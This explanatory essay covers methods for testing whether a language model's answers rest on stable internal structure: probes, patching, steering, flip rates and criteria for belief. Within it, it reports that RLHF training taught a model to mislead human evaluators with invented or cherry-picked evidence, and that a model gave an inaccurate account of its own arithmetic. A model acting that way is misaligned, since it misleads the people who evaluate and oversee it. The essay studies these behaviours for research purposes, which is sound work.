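# Testing whether a language model's coherent answer reflects stable internal structure

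## Why one coherent answer leaves the question open

A large language model usually answers a question in text that is grammatical, on topic and free of contradiction. The answer may rest on something inside the model that stays the same when a user asks in other words, in another language or at the end of a long conversation. Or the model may have built the answer from features of that one prompt, and a different prompt asking the same thing would have produced a different answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by asking the same question in many ways, reading the numbers the model computes while it answers, and altering those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

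*Framing* is everything about how a question is asked that can change without changing the correct answer, including wording, format, language, the role assigned to the model, and the conversation so far. A *stable structure* is an internal variable that encodes the answer's content across a stated range of framings and that the answer depends on. A *framing-dependent answer* is one the model produces from features of the particular prompt, without such a shared variable.

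Two questions serve as examples throughout: "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Do you experience qualia?" Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache hurts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used both questions in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They expected the answer about sound to hold in any context, and the answer about qualia to shift in a conversation about machine consciousness. When either question opens a conversation, a typical chat model answers no and gives a reason. Physics settles the question about sound, but nothing comparable settles the one about qualia, as Kaiser and Enderby (2026) acknowledge at the start of *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. A tester can therefore check whether the answer about qualia is stable,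 but not whether it is true.

### How a model computes an answer

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its calculations, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The model computes everything else afresh from the prompt. Software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model that has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*.

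Layers add to the vector and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream* and describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream $h$ after layer $\ell$ is

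$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

The MHA term comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the FFN term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a stricter version of the original description, in which the components have no channel between layers and positions other than the residual stream. Most of the experiments on stable structure therefore look for it in the residual stream.

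After the last layer $L$ the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$s = W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L), \qquad P(\text{next token is } w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_u}}$$

Here LN rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ converts it into a list $s$ with one score per possible token. The fraction, known as softmax, converts the score $s_w$ of a token $w$ into its probability by comparing it with the scores of all tokens $u$. The next token is predicted from the vector at the final position, the only position with access to the whole prompt. For the sound question, any information that affects the choice between "Yes" and "No" must therefore reach that vector before the scores are computed. This includes information from "sound" and "vacuum" and from anything else in the prompt, such as an instruction to play a character.

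The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this procedure as the basis of every chat system. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. After drawing "No", the program computes the explanation ("sound needs a medium") from text that already includes that answer, which is partly why the two fit together. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats such explanations as possible confabulations, meaning rationales that were composed after the choice and played no part in causing it.

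### What the prompt can supply

The model keeps nothing between calls. The chat application stores the dialogue and sends it again each time, as Tufino (2026) explains in *Demystifying the oracle* to physics students who assume otherwise. The application usually also adds its own text before the dialogue. Shanahan and colleagues describe this hidden preamble as a stage direction that specifies what sort of character is speaking. A user who types only "Do you experience qualia?" may therefore also be submitting a description of a polite AI assistant, and that description may account for much of the model's denial.

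*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) shows how much a prompt can contribute to a model's answer. The researchers asked seven commercial models what, if anything, was the direct subjective experience "in the current state of this interaction", and varied only what came before the question. Each model went through 50 trials per condition, and another language model classified the replies. Six of the seven reported an experience in 0% of trials when nothing came before the question, in 66% to 100% after an instruction to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding output back into input, and in 0% after an instruction to write a history of the Roman empire. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, also changed its answer with the context, but in the other direction. It claimed experience in every trial with no preceding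 prompt and in only 22% after a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness.

The query is about the current state of the interaction, so a defender of these reports could object that the focusing instruction changed that state and therefore the correct answer. If so, the experiment varied more than the framing. "Do you experience qualia?" is the better test question here because it is about a lasting property, which a paragraph of instructions should not create or remove.

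Tufino's classroom demonstration avoids this difficulty because nothing in the prompt determines the right answer. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash play a short version of twenty questions, telling it that it was thinking of an object but never supplying one. After establishing that the object was man-made, he asked "Is it relatively small?" sixteen times from the same conversation history. The model answered "Yes" fourteen times, with justifications such as the object being compact enough to carry, and "No" twice. The original game, in which it answered "Yes", ended at a lamp, while a game continued from a "No" ended at a car. Each game, read alone, looks as if the model chose an object at the start and described it accurately.

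### Two explanations of the same text

Two explanations fit the answer "No, sound needs a medium to travel through." The stable-structure explanation is that training taught the model to compute the same internal variable whenever the content of this question comes up, and that the "No" depends on that variable. The framing-dependent explanation is that the phrase "vacuum of space" in a quiz-like question triggers a stock reply. In that case, the model would use different mechanisms for a question about the same physics without that phrase, and might answer it differently. For the qualia question, the two explanations are a persistent self-description and a disclaimer that the assistant role triggers.

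A little notation shows why the text cannot decide. Write $q$ for the question, $f$ for the framing and $a$ for the answer. Stable structure means $a = g(v(q))$, with the same variable $v$ for every $f$ in the stated range. A framing-dependent answer is $a = k(q, f)$, with no such variable inside $k$. For a single framing $f_0$ there is always some $k$ for which $k(q, f_0) = g(v(q))$. Both explanations then give the observed text the same probability:

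$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{stable structure}, f_0)}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{framing-dependent}, f_0)} \approx 1$$

By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. A tester may still have good reasons, independent of the answer, to favour one explanation.

Repeating the identical prompt does not help much. A hundred "No"s out of a hundred show that the model puts nearly all its probability on "No" for that prompt, which is consistent with either explanation. A mixed result does not refute stable structure either. The same history and question produce the same activations each time, apart from small numerical differences, so the 14–2 split arose when the program drew the token, and a random draw can turn up an unlikely word whatever the activations contain. The split therefore does not confirm, as Tufino claims, that the model holds no fixed internal truth.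 The lamp and the car are better evidence for that claim. Both games continued from the same history, and so from the same activations, and an object already fixed there should have been the same in both.

If a user plays a guessing game with a model and then asks which number it had picked, the question adds tokens, and the model computes a new state from the longer text. Its reply comes from that new state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating such a late report as proof of an earlier choice.

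What does separate the explanations is a comparison across prompts, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, built a case simple enough to count. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in separate fresh conversations "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times for each number. Any single "No" is perfectly sensible. But if an honest player fixes a number $x$ before hearing the question, the chance of "Yes" to number $i$ equals the chance that $x = i$, and the ten chances must add up to 1:

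$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”}) = 1$$

Seven of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, denied every number, so their sum was 0. Three had sums near 1. A sum of 1 is necessary for a fixed choice but does not prove one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, had a sum of 1.085, but this looks like luck, because the same model's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

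In the guessing game, the model's choice is stored in neither the prompt nor the weights. Facts about sound, however, appear many times in training text, and the weights may well store them in a form that survives rewording. The result from Huang and colleagues shows that a model can give sensible replies without any stored item behind them, but not that all its answers are like this, so each case has to be tested separately. Lampinen and colleagues found such a difference between the two example questions, at least in behaviour. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly in an empty context and 95.0% after a scripted conversation about machine consciousness. On questions about its own consciousness, accuracy against the researchers' answer key fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The answers from the empty context alone would have given a reader little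 reason to trust one set less than the other.

### Why fluency is weak evidence

Training produces fluency directly, so a fluent answer doesn't by itself show that anything stable lies beneath it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, all in the requested format. The paper's explanation starts with the first phase of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Spelling and sentence form follow patterns that recur everywhere, so a model learns them well, and its wrong answers will be as well formed as its right ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little to learn from when one appears only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If 20%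 of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from this phase should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Later training does not reliably remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who optimise models for such tests therefore select for confident guesses.

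Training a model on human approval can make this problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward built to imitate human judgements. Correctness barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The study used small models from that period and gave evaluators three minutes per question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The trained model's behaviour is more informative than the figure, because it cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and gave arguments that were consistent but untrue. Training can therefore make answers more consistent without improving the internal structure behind them. An assertive tone can also mislead readers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*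 (2023), evaluators were less likely to find errors in more assertive outputs.

### Tools for going further

The easiest next step is to ask again under different framings and measure the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose answer changes when only the framing does. For the sound question, one might change the word order, ask in French, or have a conversation about cooking first. Stable structure should produce a low flip rate, but several separate routes to the same answer could produce one too.

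A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the true answer to the question is yes. If a probe trained on one set of framings still works on others, that suggests a common variable, but it does not show that the model uses the variable in answering.

To learn whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change those activations. In *patching*, they replace an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. For example, they could take the activation at some layer from "Can sound travel through water?", insert it while the model processes the question about the vacuum, and see whether "No" becomes "Yes". In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations during a run. Berg and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, using directions associated with deception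 and roleplay. Suppressing these directions raised the rate of affirmative answers to a question about being conscious close to its maximum, and strengthening them reduced it sharply.

### What depends on the answer

The practical question is whether a test result will hold in a setting that nobody tested. Suppose a developer checks a model with short, neutral questions and then releases it into long conversations. The check is evidence of how the model will behave after release if the same stable structure underlies its answers in both settings, but if the answers depend on framing, the check shows little beyond how the model handles short questions. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example using questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. Gemma 3 27B answered 77.8% of them correctly in an empty context and none after a scripted conversation in which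 the model had appeared to endorse chakras and call itself a god.

The question also affects how far we can rely on what a model reports about itself. Scientific American describes how researchers traced the way Anthropic's model Claude did simple arithmetic and found a process unlike anything taught in school. When asked about its method, Claude gave a textbook account. A model can easily produce such an account from text about how people do sums.

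With qualia, there is no traced process to compare a model's answers against, and denials are at least as easy to produce from text as the arithmetic lesson. So after finding that eight open models, from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, denied being sentient, Kaiser and Enderby also asked the questions in negated form and trained classifiers on the models' activations. Some of these classifiers used runs where the system prompt ordered the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This result is firmer than the denials alone, but how much firmer depends on what the classifiers detected.

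## What would count as stable structure

The statement "the model really knows that sound needs a medium" can't be tested until someone specifies what would count against it. A tester can make it testable by naming the content that should stay the same, the framings across which it should stay the same, and the internal variable that carries it. For example, a tester might claim that at layer 20 of this model, the position of the last token's residual stream along one direction shows whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The same direction should work in English and French, in any word order, and after up to ten turns of conversation about cooking. Moving the activation to the other side along that direction should change the answer. The claim would be false if the direction doesn't work for the French prompts or if moving the activation doesn't change the answer.

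The content here is the proposition that sound cannot travel through a vacuum. The correct answer to "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" is "No", and the correct answer to "Is it impossible for sound to travel through a vacuum?" is "Yes", but both answers express that proposition. A variable that carries the proposition would have the same value for both questions, unlike one that tracks the coming word.

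A fact can also be stored somewhere in the weights without counting as stable structure, because different prompts may draw on different parts of those weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) separates dispositional beliefs, which a network would encode in its weights, from occurrent judgments, which it would encode in its activations. The paper cites experiments in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

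How stable a direction looks depends on the range of prompts used to test it, as Noël (2026) shows in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. He looked in ten small open models for a direction that marks whether a model registers that someone is testing it. He computed each direction by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that read like ordinary use, with the same task text in both. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions built from different pairs of framings had a similarity of 0.37. A tester who varied only the tasks would have called the direction almost perfectly stable. Noël's claim is about the measuring procedure, and he leaves open whether models represent being tested.

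A tester should fix the range of framings before seeing results, because it is easy to drop the ones that fail afterward. The range can also be too wide. A model that can't read Welsh will do badly in Welsh even if its English answers reflect stable structure.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation counts as something like a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

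*Accuracy* means that when researchers decode the representation, for instance with a probe, the results are mostly correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of those properties instead of truth would still pass. Herrmann and Levinstein had already seen highly accurate probes fail once the test included negated sentences.

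*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should read "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. The same decoding should also work on logical combinations of sentences. For a statement $A$ and its negation, the probabilities should satisfy

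$$P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$$

A tester can check this without knowing whether $A$ is true, so it works even for "you experience qualia". But too many sets of claims are coherent, including everything that is true in some other possible world and, at least roughly, what most Westerners believe.

*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. If the model kept truth values along the same line but reversed the direction for some topics, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different decoding. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it lets researchers decode beliefs on subjects where they have no answer key. Anyone who trains a probe on facts about sound and then applies it to qualia relies on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions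 for positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

*Use* means that the model draws on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Suppose researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, that is evidence of use. Use is hard to test in general because what a system does with a belief depends on what it is trying to do. For example, a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it writes different things than an honest one would.

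A candidate can pass three of these and fail the fourth. Imagine a probe that classifies 95% of settled statements correctly, gives opposite readings to a statement and its negation, and works unchanged on geography, arithmetic and acoustics. The researchers then reverse the reading for the umbrella sentence, and the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason. They try hundreds of other statements and get the same result. The candidate is accurate, coherent and uniform, but the model appears to reach its answers some other way. (It may also keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, or may have read it at an earlier layer, so the failure counts against this variable at this place.)

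Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient alone, and the same is true of uniformity and use. A direction that encoded sentence length could be perfectly uniform across subjects without encoding a belief about the world. Grammatical number passes a test of use, since changing "People" from plural to singular should make a model predict "is" where it had predicted "are", but it isn't a belief about the world either.

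Stable structure as defined here differs from belief in their sense in one respect, since a model could have a stable variable for a falsehood. Accuracy on settled questions helps a tester find the right variable, but that variable may still be wrong about a particular question in every framing.

### Harding's conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding asks what it takes for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input, and turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments.

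Her first condition is *Information*: the activations $h$ must bear information about the property $Z$. Information theory measures this as the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, and a probe's average error on new examples (its cross-entropy loss, $L$) puts a floor under it:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L$$

For a yes-or-no property that is true half the time, the entropy $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property. A high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might recover it.

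The second condition is *Use*, which is tested by erasing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. Harding adds that the edit should leave what other probes read from the activation roughly unchanged, to guard against damage to other information, and that the output should get worse "in an expected way". For example, a model might assign 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If erasing the subject's number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If it leads to 99% on "was", the output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with number. Similarly, an edit that turns "No, sound needs a medium" into gibberish isn't evidence about how the model represents physics.

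The third condition, *Misrepresentation*, requires that the activation could in principle carry the wrong value. To test this, an experimenter takes a case the model gets wrong, corrects the value, and sees whether the answer improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, correcting the encoded part of speech should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a network that compares inputs. In that network, an internal variable that has the value "same" for two different inputs helps explain a wrong label.

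Herrmann and Levinstein consider this third condition redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. A tester can run the experiment without settling this disagreement. The experiment is demanding because random damage to an activation will often ruin a good answer but seldom correct a bad one.

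Harding presents the three conditions as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and she treats representation as relative to a task. A tester should therefore name the task too. A variable that a model uses to answer quiz questions about sound may have no effect when it writes a space opera.

### When the answer may rightly change

None of these criteria covers what should happen as a conversation goes on. Herrmann and Levinstein leave that question open, though they mention the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that some beliefs should survive new information. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) summarise Leitgeb's condition as requiring established beliefs to persist under small, justified changes in evidence.

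The standard Bayesian rule for changing a belief shows why this is compatible with learning. After learning $E$, the new probability of $A$ should equal the old probability of $A$ given $E$:

$$P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E)$$

Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if $A$ is false as if $A$ is true. Someone who gave $A$ a probability of 0.99 should drop to about 0.96 and still believe it. Someone who began at 0.60 should drop to about 0.27 and change their mind. Both responses are correct, but only the first person's belief was stable against that evidence.

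Dies and colleagues tried to measure this kind of stability in 16 open models. They first recorded which true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings a model accepted. Then they treated more statements as true and counted how many of the original ones were no longer accepted. The added statements were either from well-known fiction (the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean) or entirely made up (the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates). The entirely made-up statements caused larger losses, up to 36.3% when the researchers put 100 of them into the prompt and up to 32.7% when they used probes.

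The first of these figures is better evidence of instability than the second. A hundred sentences about places that don't exist are no evidence about where Surat is, so a model that stops accepting that Surat is in India has changed its answer without a good reason. In the probe version, the researchers relabelled the training data and trained a new probe, and some true statements fell on the other side of its boundary. The models themselves stayed the same, so this result shows how close true and invented statements lie in activation space, but not that any model's beliefs changed.

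A tester therefore has to separate prompts that should not change the answer from prompts that may. Rewording, translation and small talk should not change it, and a flip under any of these counts against stability. A credible report of a new experiment may change it, and a model's failure to respond to such a report would be worrying. Suppositions change the content itself. Chalmers lists supposing something as a different attitude from believing it, and a model that answers "Yes" after "suppose that thin air filled all of space" has correctly answered a different question.

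Role-play instructions are a difficult case. A model told to answer as an ancient philosopher who thinks that air fills the heavens should reply "Yes" when asked whether it does, although the correct answer is still "No". The reply should change, but the model's internal variable for the physics might well stay the same. If the polite assistant is also a character, as the role-play account of chat models holds, then the default reply is no more neutral than the philosopher's.

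Prompts about qualia are harder to sort. A long conversation about machine consciousness may contain real arguments, and it is not obvious whether a model that moves towards "yes" is responding to the arguments or only to the tone. The best a tester can do is decide in advance, for each prompt, whether the content of the answer should change and which reply would be right.

### If belief is a pattern of behaviour

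Some philosophers would object to looking for belief in internal structure. On the dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would, whatever the internal mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the view with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who lands on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

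Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares belief to a personality trait. Something inside extraverts explains their behaviour, but it doesn't have to be a single switch for extraversion. He adds that people can partially match the pattern of a belief. Someone who says that a road runs north–south when asked one way, and east–west when asked another, is somewhere between believing and not believing, and doesn't need to have two contradictory beliefs stored. A model whose answer about qualia changes with the conversation might be in the same position.

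The view also makes it fairly easy for AI systems to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes through theories of belief in order of how much internal structure they require, and finds that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs under almost all of them.

Two standard objections to the dispositional view apply with some force to chat models. First, people with the same belief behave differently if they want different things, so someone who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Second, some beliefs never show in behaviour, like those of a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thought Stalin's purges were wrong. A single line in a system prompt can make a model assert almost anything, so its assertions alone are a poor guide to its dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a language model produces little behaviour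 apart from text, and that nobody can pay it for honest forecasts. The lack of other behaviour is less of a problem for an agent that books flights or runs code.

If the dispositional view is right, a tester who finds no common variable has not shown that the model lacks the belief. But the claim that a model has stable structure is about mechanism, so its truth doesn't depend on which theory of belief one accepts. Schwitzgebel allows that internal representations might be present whenever someone believes something; he just doesn't define belief in terms of them.

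We can also test how far the pattern extends, for example whether a model that says sound can't cross a vacuum also has the astronauts in its stories use radios and objects to a plan for a warning bell on the Moon. A dispositionalist should care about these results as much as anyone. The mechanism still matters for predicting what the model will do in untested settings. It also matters to a developer who plans to monitor an answer by reading one internal variable, because that variable may not exist.

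### Five possibilities and what they predict

The table below shows what a tester should expect under each of five possibilities. A tester trains a *frozen probe* once and applies it unchanged to other framings, but trains a *refitted probe* anew for each framing. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a fully reversed one.

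| Possibility | Behaviour | Frozen probe | Intervention on the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable structure | Low flip rate across the whole range | High AUROC in every framing | The same edit changes the answer in the same way everywhere |
| Stable structure, with an output that varies by framing | Answers flip where the framing calls for a different reply | High AUROC for the content, even where the replies differ | The edit changes the reply everywhere, but which way depends on the framing |
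| Several structures, each tied to a role | Low flip rate within a role, high between roles | High AUROC in the role used for training, low or reversed in others; a refitted probe works in each | The edit works in one role and does little in the rest |
| Same output from different mechanisms | Low flip rate on the framings tested, perhaps not on new ones | May drop, or may stay high by reading something the answers don't depend on | The edit changes the answer in some framings only |
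| No common structure | High or erratic flip rate | AUROC near 0.5 outside the training framings | An edit that works for one framing doesn't carry over to others |

The second possibility is the easiest to mistake for instability. Suppose the system prompt orders the model to answer every question falsely, and it answers "Yes" when asked whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If the model still computes the correct answer and then inverts it, a probe for whether sound can travel through a vacuum should read "false", as it does under a neutral prompt. Changing the internal variable that the probe reads to "true" is a stronger test. This should turn "No" into "Yes" under the neutral prompt and "Yes" into "No" under the lying prompt. An edit that only made the word "Yes" more likely would not produce the second change.

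When a model's answers change with the role it plays, behaviour alone can't show whether the roles share one structure or each have their own. Behaviour also can't distinguish a stable structure from different mechanisms that happen to give the same answers. Probes help more with the first problem than the second. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that distinct mechanisms can yield identical probing accuracies, so a tester has to intervene on the model to tell them apart.

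A frozen probe can fail in a new framing even when the framings share some structure. In Noël's data, 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all his framings, while 39.9% was specific to the wording that announced a test and 31.5% to the wording that suggested ordinary use. A probe trained on a single framing picks up both the shared part and the part specific to that framing, and it may fail elsewhere because of the specific part. Training on several framings makes the probe more likely to rely on the shared part.

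The same model can fall in different rows for different questions. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, Gemma's answers on general facts were fairly steady, which fits either stable structure or separate mechanisms that agree. Its answers about its own consciousness shifted. The model may have kept one self-description and changed only its reply, switched to another self-description along with the role, or never had one that carried over.

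## Varying the framing and measuring agreement

To measure a flip rate, a tester needs a set of prompts about the same content and, for each prompt, the reply that would express that content. The table gives both for the claim that sound cannot travel through a vacuum.

| What varies | Example | Reply that expresses the content | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is sound able to cross a region with no air or other matter in it?" | No | Asking "Can you hear anything in space?", since astronauts hear each other inside their ship |
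| Negation | "Is it impossible for sound to travel through the vacuum of space?" | Yes | Asking "Can't sound travel through a vacuum?", where a bare "yes" or "no" is ambiguous |
| Option order | "(A) Yes (B) No", then "(A) No (B) Yes" | B, then A | Counting the change of letter as a flip |
| Answer format | One word, a full sentence, or a numbered option | No, in any of these forms | Marking a correct sentence wrong because it lacks the expected word |
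| Language | "Le son peut-il se propager dans le vide spatial ?" | Non | Using a language the model reads badly |
| Deployment context | The model is writing a news article about a space station and has to settle the point | The article treats space as silent | Asking for fiction, where the physics may differ |

The negated question doesn't quite fit the definition of framing, because its correct reply is "Yes", but it belongs in the set because it can expose a habit of answering "No". A model with that habit would have a flip rate of zero on any number of paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on paraphrases of six multiple-choice benchmarks. They told the rewriting model to avoid negations and kept the answer options in order, so that only the wording of the question varied. Scores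 fell under paraphrase, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. That design isolates the effect of wording, but it can't show whether a model understands the content or is replying out of habit.

Ten paraphrases that each swap one synonym are hardly better than one. For more varied paraphrases, a tester can draw on the 26 linguistic types of rewording used in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which cover word forms, vocabulary, sentence structure and the organisation of the text. Everything except the wording should stay fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires wording variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If a tester translates the question into French and also asks for a one-word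 reply, either change could cause the answer to flip.

### Checking that the meaning survived

A rewrite that changes what is being asked can change the answer even if the model is stable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, describe a check that other testers could copy. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts, each describing an event that poses little risk to a person or animal but could damage an object. The model chooses which to deal with first. In one prompt, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in.

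The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once. Each rewrite had to keep the subject, the object, the numbers and the order of the two possible actions, and could not add hazards, moral rules or a third option. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts. Each judge decided separately whether the meaning was the same, whether the rewrite kept the task's constraints, whether the English was natural and whether the wording had changed substantially. Without the last check, near-copies would pass and make any model look stable.

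The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any criterion, without trying to repair it. That left 262 prompts. They also read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no edit that changed the meaning. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 6% of the rewrites were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$).

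Anyone reusing this procedure would do better to choose judges that are not among the models being tested. Li and colleagues used GLM 5.3 Flash as a judge and then tested it, along with three other models, on the rewrites. A judge tends to reject rewrites that it reads differently from the originals, and the same model would be most likely to change its answer on those rewrites. The filter could therefore make that model look more stable than it is.

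Li and colleagues compared how often each of the four models put the person or animal first under the original and the new wording. They measured both the share of responses that did so and the share of prompts for which at least one of four samples did. All eight confidence intervals for the change included zero, but some were wide. For Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured decisions, the interval for the second measure ran from a fall of 19.9 percentage points to a rise of 12.9, so the test could have missed a sizeable shift. Both measures are also overall rates, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

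A tester also needs prompts on which the answer should change, because a model that ignored the details would pass a test made only of paraphrases. In one ProtectionBench scene, a cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards tiles. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box. Across ten such reversed scenes, each of nine models chose the side facing the greater harm in at least 85% of responses. For the question about sound, one such prompt is "Can sound travel through water?"

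Paraphrases of "Do you experience qualia?" are harder to validate. For example, "Do you have feelings?" can be read as a question about emotions, and someone could consistently claim to see red without claiming ever to be sad. If the judges disagree about such a pair, the tester should leave it out, even though the result will then cover a narrower range of framings.

### Separating sampling noise from framing effects

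As Tufino's guessing game showed, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to such differences. A tester who asks only once with each wording can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks two yes-or-no questions, each in ten wordings. The model answers question A with "yes" 90% of the time under every wording. It always answers question B with "yes" under nine wordings and never under the tenth. Both average 90% "yes".

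| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers overall | 90% | 90% |
| Two samples under the same wording disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Two samples under different wordings disagree | 18% | 20% |

For question A, two samples disagree if one is "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ whether or not the wordings match. For question B, where the answer does depend on the wording, ten wordings make 45 pairs. The nine pairs that include the tenth wording always disagree, so the disagreement rate is $9/45 = 0.20$.

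The same comparison works for any yes-or-no question. Let $p_w$ be the probability of "yes" under wording $w$. Averaging over all pairs of different wordings $w$ and $w'$,

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \text{average of } (p_w - p_{w'})^2$$

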